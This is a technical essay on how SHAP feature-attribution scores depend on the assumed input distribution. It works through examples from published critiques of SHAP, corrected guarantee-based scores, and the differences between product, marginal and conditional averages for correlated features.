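*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* gives a numerical example with the function $-2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3 - 2x_2x_3$, explained at $(1,1,1)$. When the features are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores are $-2$, $0.5$ and $-0.5$. The product term contributes $-1$ to each of the last two scores. If each feature is instead uniform between 0 and 1, all the means are 1/2 and the scores become $-1$, $0$ and $-0.5$, so the second feature no longer has a positive score.

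*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) uses AND and OR to show that the usual names for interactions can be misleading. Under uniform inputs, AND and OR have identical main effects, and their interactions differ only in sign. Each feature's attribution at $(1,1)$ is therefore $1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8$ for AND and $1/4 - 1/8 = 1/8$ for OR. With unequal probabilities, the main effects differ too. If each feature is 1 with probability 0.9, its main effect at $(1,1)$ is 0.09 for AND and 0.01 for OR.

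The interaction also depends on which output we explain. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the logarithm of $x_1x_2$ is $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, which has no interaction. For positive features, the score of feature 1 therefore depends on the distribution of feature 2 if we explain the product, but not if we explain its logarithm.

Lengerich and colleagues also tested how much the distribution matters in models trained on real data. They calculated main effects with three weightings of the inputs: uniform, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. In models that imitated COMPAS, a system that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, the weighting substantially changed the size of the main effects. The paper is inconsistent about their signs, reporting occasional changes in one sentence and none in another. Other models predicted deaths in intensive care. In those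 designed to fit main effects before interactions, the weighting barely changed the curve for age but had a larger effect on the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that took part in many interactions.

This fits the formula for $f_1$, in which other features' means matter only through the interaction coefficient. But it doesn't test unequal probabilities alone, because the frequencies in the training data also reflect correlations between features. Interactions may also often be small in practice. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares estimated main effects with SHAP-based explanations and finds strong overall agreement across its data sets and model types. When main effects make up most of a score, a feature's own distribution matters more than the distributions of the other features.

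For linear terms and products, the scores depend on the input distribution only through the feature means. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this holds for every multilinear function of independent features, meaning one that is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. The scores are then the same as with a single baseline at the means. This fails when a feature is squared. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* includes a function with the term $0.125x_3^2$, explained at $x_3 = 1$. With a baseline of 0, this term gives feature 3 a score of about 0.12. With a normal distribution that has the same mean and a variance of 1, the score is 0, because the average of $x_3^2$ is 1.

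### Yes/no features: the score as a polynomial

A feature that can only be 0 or 1 equals its own square, so any function of binary features can be written as a multilinear polynomial. A product distribution over $n$ such features has $n$ parameters, the probabilities $p_i$ that each feature $i$ is 1. In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues treat the SHAP score as a function of these probabilities and call it the SHAP polynomial.

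This polynomial is linear in each probability when the others are held fixed. The probability of any filling is a product with one factor, $p_j$ or $1-p_j$, for each unfixed feature $j$, so no probability appears in it twice. Each $v(S)$ is a sum of such products, and the score is a weighted sum of the $v(S)$ with weights that don't depend on the distribution.

Their example is a classifier with three yes/no features, $x$, $y$ and $z$. It accepts an input if at most one feature is 1, and the explained input is all zeros. Fixing any two features at 0 guarantees acceptance. Fixing only $z$ leaves a chance $p_xp_y$ of rejection, and the other single features work the same way. With nothing fixed, the chance of rejection is $p_xp_y + p_xp_z + p_yp_z - 2p_xp_yp_z$. Putting these values into Shapley's formula, with its weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, gives

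$$\phi_z = \tfrac16\,p_z\,(3p_x + 3p_y - 4p_xp_y)$$

The other two scores follow by swapping letters. Keeping $p_x = p_y = 1/2$ and varying only $p_z$, we get:

| $p_z$ | Base value | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ | Score of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1/2 (uniform) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3/4 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |

Under uniform inputs, all three features score 1/6. If $z$ is usually 1, it ranks first, and if $z$ is usually 0, it ranks last. Cifuentes and colleagues explain that $z = 1$ makes the classifier more likely to reject, so the more often $z$ is 1, the more informative it is that $z = 0$ in this input.

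Subtracting one polynomial from another shows exactly when the ranking changes:

$$\phi_z - \phi_x = \tfrac12\,p_y\,(p_z - p_x)$$

If $p_y > 0$, $z$ ranks above $x$ whenever $p_z > p_x$, however small the gap. The three-way tie therefore comes from the equal probabilities, and it would also occur if every feature had probability 0.2.

The role of $p_z$ in this example is an instance of a general rule for yes/no features. When feature $i$ joins a subset, the explained value replaces a random one. If the two values already agree, the output doesn't change. Under a product distribution, the score is therefore

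$$\phi_i = \Pr(Y_i \neq x_i)\times K_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the random value of feature $i$ and $K_i$ is a weighted average of the effect of flipping the feature, which depends only on the probabilities of the other features. A feature's own probability can thus scale its score but can't reverse its sign. Under uniform inputs the first factor is 1/2, so the feature's own probability can at most double its score, though it can also shrink it to almost nothing. (Income could change sign in the linear example because it has values on both sides of the explained one.)

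The other features' probabilities can reverse the sign through $K_i$. Take the clinic again and suppose a model predicts how much a patient's condition will improve. The drug adds one point for most patients but subtracts three for those with kidney disease. With $x_1$ for the drug and $x_2$ for kidney disease, the model is $x_1(1-4x_2)$. The explained patient takes the drug and doesn't have kidney disease, so the prediction is 1. The scores are

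$$\phi_1 = (1-p_1)(1-2p_2),\qquad \phi_2 = 2p_2(1+p_1)$$

and if half of the patients take the drug, they come out as follows:

| Share of patients with kidney disease | Score of taking the drug | Score of not having kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 50% (uniform) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | −0.3 | 2.4 |

The drug helps this patient, but its score is zero under uniform inputs. When the drug comes first in the order, half the patients in the model's average have kidney disease, so the drug appears harmful and changes the expected output by $-1/2$. When it comes second, we already know that the patient's kidneys are healthy, so the drug appears helpful and changes the expected output by $+1/2$. These changes cancel out. At the clinic's real kidney disease rate of 5%, the drug has a larger score than kidney status.

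The polynomial also shows how uniform inputs relate to baselines. If every probability is 0 or 1, the distribution is a single baseline. Any other product distribution gives an average of the scores from these baselines, weighted by each baseline's probability. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* similarly notes that using many background samples as baselines gives the average of their individual scores. In the three-feature classifier, $z$ scores 1/3 with the baseline $(1,1,1)$, 1/2 with $(1,0,1)$ or $(0,1,1)$, and 0 with the other five. Uniform inputs weight all eight equally, which gives 1/6. Because the score is an average, it must lie between the lowest and highest baseline scores. Cifuentes and colleagues use a similar argument to calculate score intervals when the probabilities are uncertain.

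### Unequal scores for symmetric features

The three-feature classifier treats $x$, $y$ and $z$ identically, but they get different scores when their probabilities differ. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a defect. Their example is the model $x + y$, with independent features that are each 1 or 2. Feature $x$ is 2 with probability $p$, and $y$ is 2 with probability $q$. At the input $(2,2)$ the means are $1+p$ and $1+q$, so the linear formula gives scores of $1-p$ and $1-q$. If $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.1, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9. They warn that a reader of these scores may think the model treats the two features differently.

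This doesn't break Shapley's symmetry axiom, which concerns the value function $v$. Learning that $y$ is 2 raises the expected output by more than learning that $x$ is 2, so the two features are interchangeable in $f$ but not in $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a symmetry in the model carries over to the scores only if the distribution is symmetric in the same features. Uniform inputs meet this condition whenever the features have the same possible values. This is an advantage for anyone who reads the scores as a description of the model, though any product distribution with $p = q$ shares it.

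Unequal scores can still be right when the question is why one output differs from the average. Suppose a scholarship model adds one point for each of two exams that a candidate passes. Nine in ten candidates pass the first exam and one in ten passes the second, so the average is one point. A candidate who passed both has two points, and the second exam accounts for most of the difference because nearly everyone passed the first. Scores of 0.1 for the first exam and 0.9 for the second reflect this, while uniform inputs give each exam 0.5. The total is 1 either way, because the average number of passes happens to be 1 under both distributions.

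To check that the model gives the two exams equal weight, an auditor would do better to use the scores of 0.5 or the coefficients themselves. In a linear model, dividing each score by the difference between the feature's value and its mean recovers the coefficient under any product distribution. Here that gives $0.1/0.1 = 1$ and $0.9/0.9 = 1$.

When features interact, dividing each score by the feature's probability of being 1 no longer gives symmetric features equal scores. In the three-feature classifier with $p_z = 3/4$, the division gives 0.33 for $z$ and 0.375 for $x$ and $y$. This moves $z$ from the highest score to the lowest, even though the classifier is symmetric in all three features.

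## Whether the published counterexamples to SHAP scores need uniform inputs

In the clinic example, a drug that helps the patient scores zero if exactly half of all patients have kidney disease. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé have published many examples of this kind. They argue that even with exact SHAP scores, a feature that a prediction depends on can get zero, and a feature that it doesn't depend on can get a non-zero score. They first argued this for yes/no classifiers in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) and later extended the argument to models with several classes and models with numerical outputs. Their exact scores assume uniform inputs, so it isn't obvious how much of their argument holds under other distributions.

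### Features that guarantee a prediction

The charge relies on a particular definition of which features matter. A set of features guarantees a prediction if fixing them at the explained input's values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a minimal such set, meaning that the guarantee fails if we release any feature in it. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. For numerical outputs, Marques-Silva treats two outputs as the same prediction if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

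Contrastive explanations are minimal sets of features that could change the prediction if altered. Together, they contain exactly the same features as the minimal sets that guarantee the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, use this to connect relevance with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's output. Someone who wants to change the output by altering as few features as possible never needs to alter an irrelevant one.

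### A relevant feature with a score of zero

Marques-Silva and colleagues give a small regression model with two yes/no features. It outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. Otherwise,

$$f(0,0) = 1 - 6\alpha, \qquad f(0,1) = 1 + 2\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is any number except zero. The explained input is $(1,1)$, so the prediction is 1. Fixing feature 1 guarantees this prediction. Fixing feature 2 doesn't, because the output is $1+2\alpha$ if $x_1$ changes to 0. Feature 1 is therefore relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant.

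Under uniform inputs, the base value is $1-\alpha$, and the expected output is 1 with feature 1 fixed and $1+\alpha$ with feature 2 fixed. Feature 1 raises the expected output by $\alpha$ when it comes first in the order and lowers it by $\alpha$ when it comes second. Its score is therefore 0, even though it is the only feature that guarantees the prediction. Feature 2 adds $2\alpha$ when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is $\alpha$.

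To see what uniform inputs contribute, let feature 1 be 1 with probability $p$ and feature 2 be 1 with probability $q$, independently. The definitions then give

$$v(\emptyset) = 1 - 2\alpha(1-p)(3-4q), \qquad v(\{2\}) = 1 + 2\alpha(1-p)$$

while $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ are still 1. Putting these into Shapley's formula gives

$$\phi_1 = 2\alpha(1-p)(1-2q), \qquad \phi_2 = 4\alpha(1-p)(1-q)$$

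Changing $p$ scales both scores by the same factor, so only $q$ affects their ranking. With $p = 1/2$ the scores are:

| Probability that feature 2 is 1 | Score of feature 1 (relevant) | Score of feature 2 (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $0.5\alpha$ | $1.5\alpha$ |
| 0.5 (uniform) | 0 | $\alpha$ |
| 0.75 | $-0.5\alpha$ | $0.5\alpha$ |
| 0.9 | $-0.8\alpha$ | $0.2\alpha$ |
| 1 | $-\alpha$ | 0 |

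As long as $p$ is below 1, feature 1 scores exactly zero only at $q = 1/2$. But at $q = 0.51$, feature 1 scores $-0.02\alpha$ and the irrelevant feature scores $0.98\alpha$, which would mislead a reader just as much as an exact zero. The irrelevant feature has the larger absolute score for every $q$ below 3/4, and the ranking agrees with relevance only above that. The irrelevant feature's score is non-zero whenever $p$ and $q$ are both below 1.

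Someone who knows the real value of $q$ might hope that this rules the counterexample out. It rules out only this version, because we can choose new outputs to suit any $q$ below 1. Let $f(0,0) = 1 - a\alpha$ and $f(0,1) = 1 + b\alpha$, with $a$ and $b$ positive. The score of feature 1 becomes

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\alpha(1-p)\big[(1-q)a - (1+q)b\big]$$

which is zero when

$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{1+q}{1-q}$$

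For $q = 1/2$ the ratio is 3, as in the published example. For $q = 0.9$ it is 19, so the outputs $1-19\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$ again give the relevant feature a score of zero. The irrelevant feature then scores $b\alpha(1-p)$, which is zero only if $p = 1$.

Marques-Silva and colleagues describe the general method for building these counterexamples, which is to shift the averages using the model's outputs in regions that have no bearing on the prediction. The method works without uniform inputs, provided that the distribution gives those regions some probability and the model's outputs there are the right sizes.

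Létoffé and colleagues also assume uniform inputs for models with continuous features, to answer the objection that the examples rely on a few discrete values. In one of these models, both features range from $-1/2$ to $3/2$. The model outputs $x_1$ if $x_1 \ge 1/2$. Otherwise, it outputs $x_2+1$ if $x_2 \ge 1/2$ and $x_2-2$ if $x_2 < 1/2$. At $(1,1)$, uniform inputs give feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 1/2. If $x_2$ instead falls in the upper half of its range with probability $q$, but is still evenly spread within each half, feature 1 scores $1/2 - q$, so a score of exactly zero again requires $q = 1/2$.

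### Classifiers that output only 0 or 1

If a classifier outputs only 0 or 1, a counterexample cannot rely on conveniently chosen output values. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example of such a classifier with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At $(0,0,0,0)$ the output is 0. Fixing features 2, 3 and 4 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set does, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet under uniform inputs feature 1 has the largest score in absolute value, 0.17, while each of the others scores $-0.12$.

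Let feature 1 be 1 with probability $p$ and each of the others with probability $q$. The scores work out as

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{p}{4}\big[3q(1-q)^2 + 2q(1-q) + q\big], \qquad \phi_2=\phi_3=\phi_4 = -\tfrac13\big[3(1-p)q(1-q)^2 + \phi_1\big]$$

With $q = 1/2$, the irrelevant feature 1 has the largest score in absolute value if $p$ is above 6/17, or about 0.35. At $p = 0.2$, it scores 0.07 and the relevant features score $-0.12$ each, so the relevant features rank first, as they should. If $p$ is at least 1/2, feature 1 ranks first at every $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. The failure therefore occurs over a wide range of probabilities, and it can occur even if $x_1 = 1$ is rare. For example, at $p = 0.1$ the relevant features rank first when $q = 1/2$, but when $q = 0.9$ feature 1 scores 0.03 and the others score $-0.02$ each.

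### Which findings depend on the probabilities

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features at all 16 inputs. The middle column below gives their results under uniform inputs, and the last column follows from the definitions.

| What happens for at least one input | Share of functions, uniform inputs | Share under almost any other product distribution |
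|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | At least 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | Depends on the probabilities |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 0% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% | Depends on the probabilities |

The last column relies on the score being both a polynomial in the feature probabilities and an average of scores from single baselines. If a feature affects the output somewhere, there are baselines at which switching it to its explained value changes the output. We can choose one that differs from the explained input in as few features as possible, say $d$. With this baseline, the feature changes the output only when it is switched before the other $d-1$ differing features. If it still changed the output after another had been switched, there would be a suitable baseline with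 fewer differences. The feature's score with this baseline is therefore $1/d$ of the change in output, which isn't zero. A polynomial that is non-zero at one point can be zero only at exceptional combinations of probabilities, which a random choice would almost surely miss.

This argument applies equally to relevant and irrelevant features. A relevant feature therefore scores exactly zero only by coincidence, at particular probabilities, and one half happens to be a value at which many contributions cancel. An irrelevant feature normally has a non-zero score if the model uses it at all. When an irrelevant feature ranks strictly above a relevant one, the order survives small changes in the probabilities because the scores change smoothly, but larger changes can undo it.

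Huang and Marques-Silva report that initial experiments found problems in a far higher percentage of Boolean classifiers with single baselines than with uniform inputs. This isn't surprising, because a feature with the same value in the baseline as in the explained input always scores zero, even if it is relevant. Their replies to critics cover baselines but not distributions estimated from data.

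Huang and Marques-Silva also looked at two decision trees from other publications. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one at 151 of the 768 possible inputs, or 19.7%. In a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe, this happens at 82 of the 486 possible inputs, or about 17%. The scores assume uniform inputs, and the percentages also weight every possible input equally, so a combination of symptoms that no doctor has ever seen counts as much as the most common one. For five classifiers built from benchmark data sets, the rates were between 11.5% and 33.3%. The inputs tested on these classifiers came from the data, but the scores still assumed uniform inputs.

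The input distribution could matter a lot for one patient in the meningitis tree, who has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). This feature is irrelevant but scores $-0.143$, while vomiting, which is relevant, scores 0.045. Under uniform inputs, half of all patients have petechiae. A yes/no feature's score is proportional to the probability that a random patient has the other value, so if one patient in ten had petechiae and nothing else changed, the score would shrink to $-0.029$. The published ranking therefore depends on an unrealistic frequency, though we can't tell which feature would rank higher under a realistic one, because the score for vomiting could change too.

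Counterexamples exist even without uniform inputs, since for any $q$ below 1, some model gives a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant feature a non-zero score. The particular zeros and the published percentages do depend on uniform inputs.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) cites the group's results and reports that, on average, 47% of the features the SHAP software marked as relevant had only zero-weight connections to the network's hidden layer. Changing such a feature never changes the output, so with a marginal expectation its exact score is zero under every reference distribution. The 47% figure is therefore evidence of estimation error and does not support the charge against exact scores.

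### Two meanings of influence

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that an irrelevant feature should get a score of zero because it is never necessary to keep or change the prediction. The paper contrasts its examples with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0.

That statement paraphrases the dummy axiom, which applies only to features that never change the value of any subset. In the two-feature model, feature 2 changes the output by $8\alpha$ when $x_1 = 0$, so it isn't a dummy. The counterexamples are consistent with the axiom and show that a feature can influence the model's average output without being relevant to the prediction.

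Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply that SHAP scores and relevance measure different things. They answer that they can't see what meaning the scores could have that wouldn't mislead people. One possible meaning comes from the definition, which describes how the expected output moves from the base value to the prediction. In the four-feature classifier, learning that $x_1 = 0$ makes an output of 1 more likely, because $x_1 = 1$ rules it out. Feature 1 therefore has a positive score, which the negative scores of the other features outweigh. Marques-Silva and Huang reject explanations based on the sign, on the grounds that feature 1 plays no part in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. But feature 1 does play a part in changing it, since each of the three single-feature flips that change the prediction works only when $x_1 = 0$.

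A high SHAP score for an irrelevant feature would mislead a loan applicant who wants to know which facts the decision rests on. The criticism is sound when applied to the many people who read SHAP scores this way, but it is weaker when applied to someone who asks why an output differs from an average they chose deliberately.

He and Shaposhnik (2025) instead defend SHAP by pointing to its wide use and its contribution to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and rightly reply that popularity can't establish rigour.

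### Scores based on guarantees

The group doesn't propose abandoning the Shapley value. It blames the value function and replaces the expected output with a test of whether the fixed features guarantee the prediction:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a voter gets credit for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. Similarly, a feature gets credit when adding it completes a guarantee. An irrelevant feature never does this, so its score is always 0. Létoffé and colleagues call these scores corrected SHAP scores.

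In the two-feature model, $v_a$ is 1 for $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ and 0 for the other two subsets, so feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. In the four-feature classifier, features 2, 3 and 4 score 1/3 each and feature 1 scores 0. For the OR model at $(1,1)$, either feature alone guarantees the output, and each scores 1/2.

Changing $1-6\alpha$ to any other number except 1 leaves the corrected scores unchanged, because they depend only on whether an output differs from the prediction, not on how much. The construction behind the counterexamples therefore doesn't work on these scores. Corrected scores can also handle classes that have no numerical order, for which an average has no clear meaning. However, they are never negative and always add up to 1 for a non-constant model, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much.

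*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) mentions remedies from other researchers, who replace the Shapley value with other power indices from voting theory.

*Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers. So unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can compute, for all of those classifiers, a score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant.

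### Inputs that never occur

Marques-Silva also writes the guarantee as a requirement that the prediction stay the same with probability 1, given the fixed features. His papers use uniform inputs here too, but any distribution with the same support gives the same answer, so the corrected scores don't depend on how common each input is. In the two-feature model, they are 1 and 0 for all $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1.

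This removes the dependence on exact probabilities but makes the scores depend on the support, the set of inputs treated as possible. One input in that set can break a guarantee even if it occurs once in a million cases, or never. Bertossi's bank client is no older than 20 and has an overdraft above $50 million. Suppose a classifier refuses a loan only to clients with both properties, and we explain why it approved a young client without such an overdraft. Across all four combinations, having no such overdraft guarantees approval and being young doesn't, so the overdraft feature gets a corrected score of 1. But no real client has both properties, so the classifier approves every real client and the overdraft makes no difference to any of them.

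Critics of SHAP scores can't consistently object that averages include unrealistic inputs while using a definition of relevance that covers every possible input. An average over a realistic distribution gives rare inputs little weight, whereas any single input, however unrealistic, can overturn a guarantee.

Restricting the test to real inputs can give a nonzero score to a feature the classifier never uses. Suppose a second classifier refuses everybody with such an overdraft and ignores age. Across all four combinations, the overdraft feature scores 1 and age scores 0 for the same client. If we exclude the impossible combination, being young also guarantees approval, because no young client has such an overdraft. Each feature then scores 1/2.

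The group's own software, nuSHAP, makes this kind of restriction. Checking every possible input takes too long for complex models, so nuSHAP checks only the inputs in a sample, such as the training data. Marques-Silva and colleagues take this approach from Cooper and Amgoud, and acknowledge that the results are accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. A set of features counts as guaranteeing the prediction if every row in the sample that matches the explained input on those features has the same prediction. This condition is easy to meet when the sample has few rows. For example, if no other customer in the sample earns exactly 41,273, then income alone counts as guaranteeing the prediction, even if the model ignores income. Grouping incomes into bands reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how the bands are chosen.

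Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 11 data sets, giving both tools the same samples. The samples came from training data, so this comparison is closer to ordinary practice than the uniform-input examples are. They measured how much the two rankings of the top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 for the iris flower data, about 0.7 for a small logic benchmark, below 0.4 for census income data, and 0 for images of handwritten digits. Létoffé and colleagues summarise this as "essentially no correlation", which doesn't fit the first two results. The low agreement elsewhere shows that the choice of value function matters with realistic data too, but it doesn't show which ranking is wrong, because nuSHAP's scores were themselves based on guarantees that held only within the sample.

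## Correlated features: product, marginal and conditional averages

Most of the results so far assume that features are independent, which is rarely true of real data. In a clinic, doctors may avoid giving a drug to patients with kidney disease, so learning that a patient takes the drug makes kidney disease less likely. Averages that are equal under independence then differ, and the same prediction can get different scores depending on which average the software computes.

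### Three averages from one data distribution

Let $p$ be the data distribution, and let $y$ run over all the ways of filling in the unfixed features. The three value functions differ only in the weight they give each filling:

$$v_{\text{product}}(S) = \sum_y f(x_S,y)\prod_{j\notin S}p(y_j)$$

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \sum_y f(x_S,y)\,p(y)$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \sum_y f(x_S,y)\,p(y\mid x_S)$$

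The product average ignores every dependence in the data. In practice, the marginal expectation takes all the unfixed values from one row of the background sample at a time, so they fit each other but may not fit the fixed values. Of the three, only the conditional expectation also makes them fit the fixed values.

If the features are independent, $p(y\mid x_S) = p(y) = \prod_j p(y_j)$, so all three averages are equal. A worked example with uniform inputs therefore can't show how much the choice between them matters.

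The simplest case in which they differ has two yes/no features that are always equal, so that $P(0,0) = P(1,1) = 1/2$. Each feature is 1 half of the time, so the product distribution built from these data is the uniform distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi use this case with the model $x_1x_2$, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use it with the model $x_1$, which ignores the second feature. At the input $(1,1)$ the results are:

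| Model | Average | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | Product (uniform) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| $x_1x_2$ | Marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1x_2$ | Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1$ | Product (uniform) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5, 0 |
| $x_1$ | Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5, 0 |
| $x_1$ | Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

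For $x_1x_2$, the product average lowers the base value to 1/4 because it treats two features that are always equal as independent. The marginal and conditional expectations happen to give the same scores. Under the marginal expectation, fixing one feature at 1 leaves the other random, so the expected output stays at 1/2 until the second is fixed. Under the conditional expectation, fixing either feature at 1 means the other must also be 1, so whichever feature is fixed first gets all the credit.

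For the function $x_1$, the conditional expectation gives half the credit to $x_2$, which isn't in the formula. Learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because it implies that $x_1 = 1$.

With less regular data, all the averages can disagree. Merrick and Taly (2020), in *The Explanation Game: Explaining Machine Learning Models with Cooperative Game Theory*, imagine a moving company that uses a model to decide whom to hire. Of the applicants, 50% are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who aren't, and 10% are women who aren't. One model hires every man. The other hires only men who lift well. For a man who lifts well, both output 1, and the scores for being male and for lifting are:

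| Average | Hires every man: male, lifting | Hires men who lift well: male, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| Product | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| Marginal | 0.10, 0 | 0.050, 0.450 |
| Conditional | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |

The conditional scores would mislead an auditor looking for sex discrimination in the first model, because they make lifting look as important as being male. For the second model, only the uniform average gives equal scores to two features that the model treats identically. But it does so by counting a quarter of applicants as women who lift well, and the data contain none.

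### Inputs that the data never contain

Uniform, product and marginal averages all evaluate the model on composite inputs that may never occur. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. Training fits the model to real inputs, so its outputs on these combinations could be almost anything.

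The two features that are always equal show what this does to the scores. The models $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1$ OR $x_2$ give the same output for both inputs that occur, so no test on real data could tell them apart. Their scores at $(1,1)$ are nevertheless quite different:

| Model | Product (uniform) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
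| $x_1x_2$ | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The marginal scores of such models can differ by any amount. Zhao and colleagues take a feature $x_1$ that is always twice $x_2$, such as the same price in two currencies. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ both equal $21x_2$. If both features have mean zero, the marginal scores at $(2,1)$ are 20 and 1 for the first model but 2 and 19 for the second. The model $110x_1 - 199x_2$ also equals $21x_2$ on these data, and its marginal scores at the same point are 220 and $-199$. The conditional expectation gives each feature 10.5 for all three models.

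Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the same point for any data whose features satisfy exact equations. Adding such an equation to the model changes its formula but not its outputs on real inputs, so it can change marginal scores but not conditional ones. Someone could use this to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature by changing the model only where there are no data.

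Zhao and colleagues measured how often composite inputs are implausible. They trained a classifier to distinguish real rows from composites with uniformly drawn values, and counted an input as implausible if the classifier gave it a score below 0.3. One data set contains hourly bike rentals and the other contains census records:

| How the unfixed features are filled | Bike rentals | Census |
|---|---|---|
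| Uniform | 87% | 90% |
| Product | 76% | 69% |
| Single baseline | 67% | 76% |
| Marginal | 54% | 45% |

The exact percentages depend on the threshold and the classifier. Because the classifier learned only from uniform composites, it may also miss subtler mismatches, such as those the marginal expectation produces. Still, uniform filling was the worst in both data sets, and even with the marginal expectation, about half of the inputs fell outside the data.

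It is harder to test whether this leads to wrong explanations, because for most models nobody knows the right explanation. Frye and colleagues built a case with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, which is 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features are readings of the opposite value, and a model has to detect these outliers. The model did so perfectly, and Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if the first five features had the five highest scores. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level.

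The marginal expectation did badly because it combined values from rows whose hidden value was 0 with values from rows whose hidden value was 1. The combined rows look like outliers, so the model often detected an outlier before any of the five unusual features had been fixed. This test is close to a worst case for the marginal expectation, since the model's only task is to detect broken correlations. It shows that the error can be large, but the error may be much smaller for models with other tasks.

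Frye and colleagues found a related problem when they averaged the scores for the correct class over a data set. This average divides the model's accuracy among its features. In one artificial data set, severe disease leads to both more treatment and more deaths, while treatment slightly lowers the risk of death for patients of equal severity. The marginal expectation gave treatment a negative share, as if knowing about it made the model less accurate. The conditional expectation gave every feature a positive share. The marginal expectation also produced a large negative share in real data on abalone (a shellfish), where the features are closely related measurements of length and weight.

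*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats evaluating the model on combinations of feature values that may not occur as a real drawback when the question is which features carry information in the data. This matters less to someone who wants to know how the model would respond if a single input were changed in the computer, because that question is itself about such combinations.

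### Credit for features the model never reads

The conditional expectation avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does use. Janzing and colleagues explain that, for the model $x_1$, this doesn't violate Shapley's dummy axiom, because $v(\{2\})$ differs from $v(\emptyset)$.

The credit given to an unused feature can be large. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with three possible inputs $(x,y)$. The input $(5,5)$ is very rare, while $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ share the remaining probability equally. The model is $y^2$, which does not depend on $x$. Its average output is about 2.5, and its output at $(5,5)$ is 25. Knowing either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ identifies the rare input, so each feature gets half of the difference, about 11.25.

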